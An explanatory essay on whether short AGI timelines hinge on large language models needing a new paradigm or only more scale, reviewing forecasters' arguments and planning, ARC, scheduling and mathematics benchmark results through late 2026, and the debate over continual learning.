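# How short AI timelines depend on whether general reasoning needs a new paradigm or only more scale

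## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as capable humans. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but many forecasters expect it within a few years, mostly by extrapolating the progress of large language models. Whether this extrapolation is reliable depends on whether developers can improve these models all the way to AGI, or whether the models lack something that only a different kind of system could supply.

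A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict text. Developers feed it an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. Current LLMs then get considerable further training, including practice at working through problems before answering, and many can handle images and use software tools. Scaling means improving a known kind of system by giving it more computation, data or thinking time. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and build scaffolding around it, which is software that gives it tools, a memory or repeated attempts at a task. Because the quantities grow so fast, people in the field count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They usually count effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that is twice as efficient counts as twice the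 computation.

A timeline, in this literature, is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI capability arrives. People tend to quote only the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, but someone whose median is fifteen years away can still put 25% on the next four years. Medians can also be unstable. One participant in the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* reported a median for superintelligence that was decades away after talking with certain colleagues, and single-digit years away after talking with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The participant seems to have been moving between two pictures of how such a system gets built, each with its own date, more than expressing uncertainty about one number.

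### The argument of June 2024

Two such pictures appeared in the same month. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He based this on counting orders of magnitude. GPT-2 (2019) could barely write a few coherent sentences, while GPT-4 (2023) outscored most high-school students on standard exams. Between the two, training computation grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, and better algorithms added perhaps another factor of 10 to 100. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute, which combines both kinds of growth, to rise a further 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. (His yearly trend rates, half an order of magnitude from hardware and half from algorithms, give only 10,000-fold. Reaching 100,000-fold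 requires the larger of the computer clusters he thought plausible.) He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for fixes, such as tools and scaffolding, that let a model use abilities it already has. He reasoned that one jump of that size had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-schooler, so another might produce something like a remote colleague.

The argument is weakest where it infers ability from computation. Aschenbrenner admits that the preschooler comparison is a rough analogy. The extrapolation works only if more effective compute can supply the abilities that are still missing.

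François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought scaling made LLMs more skilful at more tasks but no more intelligent. By intelligence he meant the ability to master an unfamiliar problem quickly from little data. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he described an LLM as a huge memory that stores patterns and small programs and retrieves the right one when a familiar problem appears. His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting each letter a fixed number of places. He said LLMs of the time could manage shifts of three or five, because those are common on the internet, but failed at nine, although the method is identical. Chollet had designed ARC, a set of small grid puzzles that each follow a rule the solver has not met before, and he and Mike Knoop were launching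 a prize for solving it. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new to it.

The two men could accept every line on Aschenbrenner's graphs and still disagree about what the lines measure. A researcher who writes as eggsyntax addressed this disagreement later that month in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. (A crux is a point in a dispute that, once settled, should change one side's view.) Eggsyntax defined general reasoning as careful, precise, step-by-step thinking that still works in novel situations. This ability is a matter of degree. Humans can reason, even though they cannot play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, a game with simple rules, in their heads. For an LLM, "novel" means unlike its training data, but eggsyntax conceded in a later review that nobody has a good account of what falls within that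 data's reach. This is one reason people can draw opposite conclusions from the same test result.

The argument is a chain of questions. Researchers had observed LLMs failing at tasks that most people find fairly easy, such as rearranging blocks, scheduling meetings and solving Chollet's puzzles.

- Is the failure real, or an illusion?
- If it is real, will scaling remove it?
- If scaling will not, can scaffolding get round it?

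A favourable answer to any question in the chain removes the objection to Aschenbrenner's extrapolation. If every answer is unfavourable, getting from current AI to AGI requires at least one significant breakthrough.

On scaling there was already a serious argument for optimism. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had suggested that models fail at long tasks because they are unreliable, not because they lack an ability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete fifteen steps in a row with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. It fails more often than it succeeds, and yet there is no single step it cannot do. Cut the error rate to 1% per step and the figure rises to 86%. If this is the whole story, scaling fixes the problem. It does not seem to be the whole story, because merely renaming the objects in the block problems made performance collapse, and renaming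 adds no steps. (Whether the renaming was a fair test is another matter.)

Scaffolding looked promising because a model that plans badly can hand the planning to a conventional planning program, or write code and run it. But eggsyntax noted that early agent scaffolds such as AutoGPT had disappointed. Scaffolding may also be too slow for many purposes if the model has to describe a request to an outside tool, wait, and read the reply for every piece of hard thinking. It may still be fast enough for original research, where people will happily wait.

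A fundamental limit is a shortcoming that neither feasible scaling nor added tools would remove. The word "feasible" matters because, according to theoretical results that eggsyntax cites, the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, can in principle carry out general reasoning if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps. Those results leave open whether training on text would ever find such a solution at an affordable cost.

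LLMs could have a fundamental limit and still keep improving. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a firm sceptic about LLMs, set out his position in April 2023 in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, and in June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines get better with every version and are not going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep improving at many things while staying bad at certain others that matter. A rising benchmark score is evidence against this claim only if the benchmark tests the ability that LLMs supposedly lack.

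### What eggsyntax kept and what eggsyntax gave up

The June 2024 post claims that if LLMs have a fundamental limit on general reasoning, short timelines become much less plausible. This conditional claim is easy to confuse with the factual claim that LLMs do have such a limit. Eggsyntax never quite asserted the factual claim, only that the evidence left it a real possibility.

The evidence shifted within months, when o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, produced much better results. These results prompted eggsyntax to publish *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* in November 2024. The review of the original post, written eighteen months after that post, keeps the conditional claim and says the case for general reasoning in LLMs has grown significantly stronger. On the series page, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax goes further and sees no fundamental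 architectural limitation that would keep LLMs from reaching AGI.

However, the part that survived is weaker than it looks, because "at least one breakthrough away" gives a minimum number of missing discoveries, while a timeline needs a number of years. Byrnes is far more confident than eggsyntax ever was that the limit exists, yet he wrote in 2023 that ten or twenty years is more than enough time for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that do not yet exist. A limit pushes the date later, but we can't tell by how much without estimating how long the breakthrough would take, which presumably depends on how big it has to be.

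### How new is a new paradigm?

A new paradigm is a way of building AI that differs from current LLMs in its basic learning method or architecture, not only in size or tuning. People disagree about how large the difference must be. Byrnes sorts possible future systems by how far their algorithms depart from LLMs, and he expects the departure to be large. A commenter on his post pointed out that "LLMs will never reach AGI" can mean that scaling up the present design will not be enough, or that the transformer must be replaced. It can also mean that a transformer will not reach AGI by learning to predict text, but might with other data or another training objective.

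The training objective has arguably changed already. Developers now reward models for reasoning their way to correct answers, and the result is still called an LLM. So when people say that LLMs overcame the failures of 2024, that may be partly because the term now covers more kinds of system. Eggsyntax partly concedes a similar point in a footnote, saying that the comparison between o1-preview and earlier models is not quite like for like because o1-preview uses much more computation on each answer. Eggsyntax adds that this hardly matters if the question is what such systems can do at all. That seems right for forecasting dates, but the difference does matter for deciding who won the argument, which is a fair amount of what people are disputing.

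Patel's interview with Chollet contains the same ambiguity. Patel put to Chollet the view that models do need some way of adapting while they work on a problem, but that this is fairly straightforward to add to a scaled-up model. Chollet replied that it was not a technical detail and said, "It is everything." If a laboratory added such a component, both could conclude that they had been right.

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests a neater way to put the question in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), which is to treat AI methods as a family tree and ask how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. Neural networks go back to the 1950s, modern deep learning to about 2010, the transformer to 2017, and long written-out reasoning to 2024. On Alexander's reading, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks AGI may well use deep learning but not LLMs, while Gary Marcus,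 another prominent critic, expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

Byrnes expects a bigger change than most. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he expects a very different learning algorithm, one resembling whatever the human cortex does, and he does not think that images, reward-based training or scaffolding will ever turn an LLM into it. Aschenbrenner is at the other end of the range, and his forecast could fairly be classed as either scaling or a small change of paradigm. He warned that developers were running short of internet text and that the current approach would stop producing gains without something new, and his optimistic estimates allowed for "Transformer-like breakthroughs".

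### Which AGI?

The finishing line moves too. Patel asked Chollet to imagine that someone records every remote worker's screen, trains a model on the skills in the recordings, and puts all those workers out of a job, with trillions of dollars of output to show for it. Would that still be memorisation? Yes, said Chollet: memorisation can automate almost anything, so long as the work does not change. Now suppose it happens in 2030. Someone who defines AGI by the jobs it can do will say that AGI arrived in 2030. Chollet will say that it has not arrived, and may go on saying so for another twenty years. They agree about how the model works and about which jobs have gone, and their dates for AGI are still decades apart. (Chollet did not expect any of this. He predicted in the same conversation that there would be more software engineers in five years, not fewer.)

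Forecasters define their milestones differently. AGI, as eggsyntax defines it, does the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of humans. Byrnes sets a higher bar, and his test case is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human intervention. Aschenbrenner's 2027 date is for a narrower milestone, AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. When two forecasts differ by several years, the first thing to check is whether they refer to the same milestone.

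### Four cases

Even once the capability is fixed, whether scaling is enough to reach it does not determine the date. Scaling may be enough and fast, as Aschenbrenner thought. It may also be enough but slow, if AGI needs more orders of magnitude of scaling than the world can quickly pay for. A commenter on *A bear case*, a set of predictions about AI progress, expects a slowdown between about 2028 and 2034, because scaling faster takes exponentially more money. If AGI needs much more scaling than has been done by then, it could be a long way off even if it requires no new idea.

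AGI may instead need a new paradigm, which could come soon or late. Alexander argues that the switch might cause little delay, because the computers for it already exist and the leading laboratories already have proposals. Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but says that nobody knows. The low end of that range is hard to distinguish from a forecast based on scaling, and the high end puts AGI around 2050.

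## Were the reasoning failures of 2023 and 2024 a real limit?

Eggsyntax's doubts in June 2024 rested mainly on three tests that LLMs were failing: rearranging blocks, scheduling, and Chollet's ARC puzzles. The best models now do well on all three. On the blocks and ARC, this reflects a large improvement in what models can do. The scheduling test had so many faults that neither the early failures nor the later successes mean much.

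### Blocks

In a block problem, a hand moves one block at a time, and the solver has to list the moves that turn one arrangement into another. If block B sits on block C and the goal is to have C on B, four moves are enough: lift B off C, put B down, pick up C, and place it on B. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has long been sceptical that LLMs can plan, built a test suite around such problems with his colleagues and described it in *PlanBench* (2022). The set they have used ever since contains 600 problems, each with three to five blocks.

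The group also made a disguised version that changes the words but keeps the rules. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a disguised version of the example above, in which "craves b c" means that B is on C and the solution is "feast b c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c b". A solver that works from the rules should do equally well whatever the names are. GPT-4 solved 34% of the plain problems but only 4.3% of the disguised ones, and 2% when the new names were random strings. The researchers concluded that its success on the plain version probably came from pattern-matching rather than reasoning.

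Two other results supported the same conclusion. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave GPT-4 the key for translating the disguised words back into ordinary ones, and its score rose only to 10%. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model given the disguised rules tended to revert to moves from the ordinary blocks problem.

However, Eggsyntax noted in a footnote that the disguise conflicts with normal English usage, since nobody "feasts" an object, and that a person would find the random strings nearly incomprehensible. The human comparison rested on little evidence. A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* pointed out that the 78% human success rate came from giving 50 people the same problem, picked at random from the 600.

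Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview within about a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. No earlier model had reached 5% on the disguised problems. The disguise might have leaked into the training data by then, so they made a new one from random strings. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems, while earlier models had scored at or near zero.

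The researchers guessed that o1-preview was a modified GPT-4o with extra training in how to reason. GPT-4o had solved fewer than 1% of the disguised problems. If the guess is right, the jump came from a new kind of training rather than a bigger model, so sceptics who doubted that a larger GPT-4 would ever learn to plan may have been right. But the new training arrived very quickly, and most people still call the result an LLM.

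o1-preview was far from robust. On 110 larger problems, which needed 20 to 40 moves, it solved only 23.6%, even with no disguise. When the researchers gave it 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 of them and wrote out a complete, impossible plan for 54. (Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solves all 600 of the original problems, disguised or not, in about a quarter of a second each.)

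Later models did much better on long problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks across eight kinds of planning problem. The block tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 moves. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, with half an hour for each task, solved 234. With every name replaced by a random string, GPT-4.1 solved none and GPT-5 solved 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

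Gemini's written reasoning shows that in four of the eight kinds of problem, including blocks, it recognised the familiar puzzle behind the random names from the structure of the rules, so memory may have helped it there. In the other four kinds, where it never recognised the puzzle, it solved 141 tasks with the normal names and 134 with random ones, so it is unlikely that it was matching words.

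The results in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) look odd beside these. Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of the disguised block problems, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. Across four PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model from the same company, averaged about 77%. The larger model is unlikely to lack an ability that the smaller one has. More likely, the two ran with different settings, such as limits on how long they could reason, but this is a guess.

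Scaffolding fixed the failure in any case. La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into a formal language and pass it to a conventional planner, and it then solved every disguised block problem. Eggsyntax had asked in 2024 whether tools could get around a failure that scaling did not remove. They can for planning problems of this kind, though not always. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, the same arrangement lowered Gemini's scores.

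### Scheduling

The scheduling test was *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a set of everyday planning problems from Google DeepMind. One sample problem is to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14, and may take only direct flights, which run between London and Bucharest and between London and Reykjavik. Other problems involve finding a free slot in several people's calendars, or planning a route around San Francisco to meet as many friends as possible.

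The prompt contained all the information the model needed. Even so, the best scores were 34.8% on trips, 47% on meeting friends and 48.9% on calendars, and no model reached 5% on trips with ten cities. Each constraint is trivial to check by itself, so the collapse suggested that models were producing plausible-looking itineraries without working through the constraints. (It would also fit a model that reasons but slips now and then, since more cities mean more chances to slip.)

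The days in the sample problem add up to 16, not 14. It has a solution only if a travel day counts as a full day in both cities, with the traveller in Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. A commenter on eggsyntax's post noticed this, and also found a sample meeting problem that left out a travel time needed for the official solution. The scoring accepted only an exact match with the answer key. Each prompt began with five solved examples, from which the model could have worked out how to count travel days, but a test of reasoning shouldn't depend on that.

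La Malfa and colleagues later inspected the answer key and found the same ambiguity, along with calendar problems that have several correct answers but only one in the key. GPT-5 lost marks because it counted a travel day only towards the departure city, which may be why GPT-5.4 scored 83% on calendars and 5% on trips. Gemini-3-flash scored 98% on trips, so a model can learn the convention. Their own marking also varied by as much as 12 percentage points when GPT-5-mini, the judge, marked the same set of GPT-5.4's answers three times. Eggsyntax had already conceded in November 2024 that the scheduling evidence looked weak almost as soon as the original post was up.

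### ARC

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and then a new "before" grid for which the solver must produce the "after". In one easy puzzle, the rule is to fill every closed green outline with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles should help little. Chollet therefore took LLMs' failure on ARC as a sign that they retrieve stored patterns and cannot adapt to anything new.

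In 2024 GPT-4o solved 9% of ARC's public evaluation puzzles, and o1-preview later solved 21.2%. The prize required 85%. There was little evidence at the time that people find the puzzles easy. According to a commenter on eggsyntax's post, the evidence for the evaluation puzzles was a statement that two people had between them solved them all. By December 2025, when eggsyntax reviewed the post, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85% on the original ARC, and hardly anyone had remarked on it. The model could not win the prize, which was open only to entrants who would publish their systems.

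By then a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, had come out, and ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to discover by trying things.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 9% (GPT-4o, 2024) | above 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, by December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
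| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (frontier models, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The 3% comes from Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2, the launch score from the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3, and the November 2026 scores from ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly but not immediately. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6%. The winner of that year's public competition, where entries must run on a small budget, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry a year later scored 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%.

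In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model on the standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between the scores as a reason to distrust the higher one.

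For ranking models against each other, that is fair, since the standard setup gives every model the same interface. But a fundamental limit is one that added tools would not remove, and here better memory between moves removed nearly all of the failures. So the higher number is the relevant one for this question. (The standard setup may not stay behind for long. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it in November, by Mowshowitz's account.)

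Chollet had said he would change his mind if models could adapt on the fly to something truly new, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this directly. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, writing down the rules of each game as logical statements in its own shorthand. The games may not have been entirely new to it, because developers can practise on public examples of the same style. When the format changed from grids to games, scores started again from under 1%, so what models had learned from the grids did not carry over immediately. With the adapted setup, models took six months to catch up, and whether that is quick depends on how much of the time went into practising for this particular test.

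In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed, and he felt vindicated because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and an OpenAI product was now building them. He did not accept the result as proof of AGI, and thought the key question was how robust the ability is.

### What a transformer can compute

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the transformer itself caused the failures of 2024. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however hard the problem is. Many problems need more sequential operations as they get bigger. But each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can write down an intermediate result and continue from it.

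In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of steps they write out may grow as a polynomial in the size of the problem (its square or cube, say). These problems include most of what people regard as practical computation. The main part of the proof shows how to set the network's weights so that each written step carries out one step of the ordinary computer's program.

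The proof shows that suitable parameter settings exist, but not that training will find them. Training gradually adjusts the parameters towards whatever predicts text or earns rewards, and it may settle on a large collection of special cases that does just as well on the training data. The theorem therefore rules out the claim that no transformer could do general reasoning even with room to write out intermediate steps, but it does not address Chollet's complaint, which is about what LLMs in fact learn.

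### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, seemed to show models failing in just this way. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size the experimenter can increase. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of discs, but the number of moves needed roughly doubles with each added disc, from 127 for seven discs to 255 for eight.

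Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight discs, and that OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Mirzadeh told him that giving the models the procedure to follow did not help. Marcus took this as confirmation of his view, which he had held since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He thought the chances of such models reaching AGI were "truly remote".

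He also conceded a weakness in the argument, since many people make mistakes with eight discs too. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that a system with gigabytes of memory should not make such mistakes. That may be a reasonable standard for AGI, but it changes the claim from "cannot reason" to "reasons no more reliably than a person", which is a much weaker objection to short timelines.

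In a published comment on the experiment, Lawsen objected that a full list of moves for a large tower can exceed the length a model may write, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The first objection applies to very tall towers, but it does not explain the failures with eight discs, where the 255 moves fit comfortably in an answer. Results from newer models weaken Marcus's conclusion more directly. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi problems unaided and 91% with a conventional planner. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, although the task was scheduling lifts, which is different and probably easier.

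### Was it only unreliability?

Douglas and Bricken's explanation, that small errors add up over many steps, does not require models to lack any ability. It predicts that if the error rate per step stays constant, a model's score on short problems determines its score on long ones.

A constant error rate per move does not fit o1-preview's results. The model solved 97.8% of block problems that needed between 2 and 16 moves. The expected fall is steepest if all of these took only two moves and all the long problems took forty. Even then, a constant error rate would give about 64% on the long problems, but o1-preview solved 23.6%. The tower results don't fit either. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time with seven should succeed about 64% of the time with eight, but Claude almost never did.

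So errors did not add up at a steady rate. Either each step became harder because there was more to keep track of, or the models reached a limit on how much reasoning they could do. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected the latter for o1-preview, because the amount of reasoning it did levelled off on longer problems, as if OpenAI had capped it.

However, unreliability could explain much of the disguise's effect. For a plan of nine moves, the middle of the range, o1-preview's fall from 97.8% to 52.8% is what one would see if its success rate per move dropped from 99.8% to 93%. GPT-4's fall from 34% to about 4% corresponds to a drop from 89% to 70% per move. On this reading, even GPT-4 got most individual moves right under the disguise but rarely got all nine right. It still wasn't working purely from the rules, because a solver that did would show no drop at all. But the figures suggest that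 neither "can reason" nor "can't reason" described GPT-4 well.

The failures did not last, whatever their mix of causes. To have an even chance of completing 1,729 steps, a model must get each step right 99.96% of the time, either on the first try or by noticing and fixing its mistakes.

### Open problems in mathematics

Puzzles used to test a model can leak into its training data or resemble problems already there. Because the solution to an unsolved problem can't, the mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence on whether models can solve novel problems. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI. In early December, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, and a computer checked the main result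 line by line.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is that many other results in computer science depended on. According to Anthropic's announcement, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI systems were not mostly finding counterexamples.

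These results bear on both parts of eggsyntax's definition of general reasoning, care and novelty. A long proof requires care because one wrong step can ruin it, and an open problem involves at least some novelty. The models must be recombining techniques from their training data, but mathematicians also recombine techniques they have learned. If pattern-matching can settle problems that experts failed to solve for decades, then we can no longer infer what a system can't do from the fact that it is pattern-matching.

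A better reason for caution is that it is unclear from the phrase "with AI" how much the people involved contributed to the Riemann proof. The Claude algorithm is cleaner evidence of a model's own reasoning. Mathematics also suits LLMs unusually well. Because a computer can check a proof, developers can reward a model for correct ones during training, and a system can make many attempts and keep the one that works. A published proof therefore shows what a model can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. Marcus suspected that GPT-6 Astra, too, would do best where answers can be verified and would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and the mathematical results are consistent with that.

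### What remains

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built these from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%.

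The extra loss of about ten points means that models also sometimes fail on questions they can answer. A model that simply lacked the ability to answer certain questions would get them wrong every time, so repeating them would not lower its score further. Part of the loss may come from the variants, which would expose reliance on a particular wording, as the disguised blocks once did. But random errors would be enough to cause it. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time.

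Visual perception, rather than reasoning in words, accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did on text. For someone who wants an AI system to do a job unchecked, 86% on easy questions is still poor, even given that Kelly and colleagues chose questions likely to cause trouble. But it is not good evidence for a fundamental limit on general reasoning, because this sort of unreliability has kept shrinking as models improved.

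Passing a test refutes the claim that LLMs cannot do what that test requires, but not the claim that they lack some unspecified ability. A sceptic can accept every score above, attribute each one to training aimed at that kind of problem, and predict that models will keep failing in puzzling ways at important tasks for which nobody has trained them. The prediction may be true, but nobody can check it until someone names the task. In 2024 eggsyntax named the three tasks that seemed the most compelling, and within five months thought that all three had lost much of their force as evidence. On the series page, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax now gives an 80% chance that LLMs reach AGI if progress continues as expected.

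The missing fifth is defensible, because nearly all of these tests consist of self-contained problems that the model can finish in one session and then forget. None of them measures continual learning, the lasting improvement that a person gets from months in a job.

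## What ability do sceptics say current models still lack?

Current LLMs do not get better at a job by doing it, as people do. After a few months, an employee knows which customers complain about everything and which of the boss's deadlines are real, and has picked up skills that nobody wrote down. Developers train a model, freeze its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and release it, and using the model does not change them. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a model that discusses a topic in one conversation and remembers nothing of it in the next, unless the software around it kept a record.

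Since mid-2025, Patel has regarded this lack of continual learning as the main obstacle to AGI. Scaling does not obviously remove it, because a larger model knows more at release but still does not learn afterwards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), told Patel in September 2025 that the problem is more fundamental, because LLMs learn what a person would say when they should be learning what happens as a result of their own actions. He thinks a system that learned as animals do would not need a separate training phase. Both men would be wrong if an LLM did a job clearly better in its sixth month than in its first, without its developers retraining it for that job.

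Patel's evidence comes partly from robotics. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little practice. So the hardware is good enough, and a system that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Instead, companies have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

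### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Byrnes thinks LLMs get most of their ability from imitating the human text they trained on. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026), Byrnes argues that this imitation won't give an LLM the ability to learn, however big the model is, even though people wrote much of that text while they were learning things.

Suppose a program starts out bad at the Atari game Breakout and becomes expert over a million rounds of practice, each of which changes its weights. Developers train a transformer on the whole process to predict the program's next move, then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep improving as the program did, the frozen transformer would have to compute, while choosing each move, the result of millions of changes to a different network's weights. An imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible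 programs until it found the learning method itself. A real transformer is limited to what its own network can approximate, which Byrnes thinks is a small number of learning steps.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. An LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics). Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of learning itself, at least in a way that would carry over to someone spending years building a field that nobody has written about. He thinks a longer memory wouldn't help, just as a good set of notebooks couldn't turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert.

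Byrnes describes a test that could prove him wrong. Researchers would remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from the training data and train a new LLM on what remains. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, which is the text it can see while it answers, and give it hard problems that go beyond the textbooks. Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't solve them. Nobody has run the experiment, and it would be expensive because linear algebra appears throughout science and engineering. A cheaper version is to invent an odd programming language, keep it off the internet, and see whether a model can become as good at it as its inventor. Byrnes guesses that it couldn't, though he is less sure.

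His reason is that people have to learn some concepts before others. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. If these concepts are not in a transformer's weights, it has to build them from nothing within its fixed number of layers, and then do so again for the next word, because information cannot flow from later layers back to earlier ones. It can write notes, but they are only more text about concepts it doesn't understand. A human student can use her notes in March because what she has learned since January has changed her. If she had been given the same notes in January, she would still have needed weeks to make sense of them.

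A commenter on the post agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought further scaling might be enough to pass it. The commenter argued that a model could learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, such as an analogy with something it already knows, and then use them when generating later words instead of deriving everything again. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would reward doing this well. Byrnes replied that even the best textbook could not explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass.

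This disagreement is about efficiency, and neither side has numbers. Byrnes accepts that a transformer with room to write can in principle carry out any learning procedure, as the theorem on written-out steps implies. But he thinks this would be absurdly inefficient and that training would never find the solution. There is a little evidence against his view from another commenter, who trained a small network to imitate a strategy for choosing between gambles with unknown odds over 50 steps, and reported that it kept learning successfully until step 100. However, this was a toy problem, much shorter and simpler than what a person learns over a career.

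Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from this post that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. He believes something close to that, but he has never published his full case, partly because publishing it could, if he is right, help developers build something he considers extremely dangerous. This is a respectable reason, but it means nobody else can check the rest of the argument.

### The chess engine comparison

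In a June 2026 note added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes says he basically stands by his scepticism. He extends his comparison of LLMs with chess engines by imagining an exam that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. The engines would be stuck at 50%, however much better they became at chess.

The comparison clarifies the claim but is not evidence for it. A chess engine can only output chess moves, so it will predictably fail the sports trivia half of the exam. An LLM can attempt anything that people can put into words, so Byrnes has to specify what it can't do. He says it can't invent new concepts and then build on them for years, as humanity did when it created mathematics and science with no one to copy from. In March he noted that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs, despite their achievements, had not produced useful new concepts.

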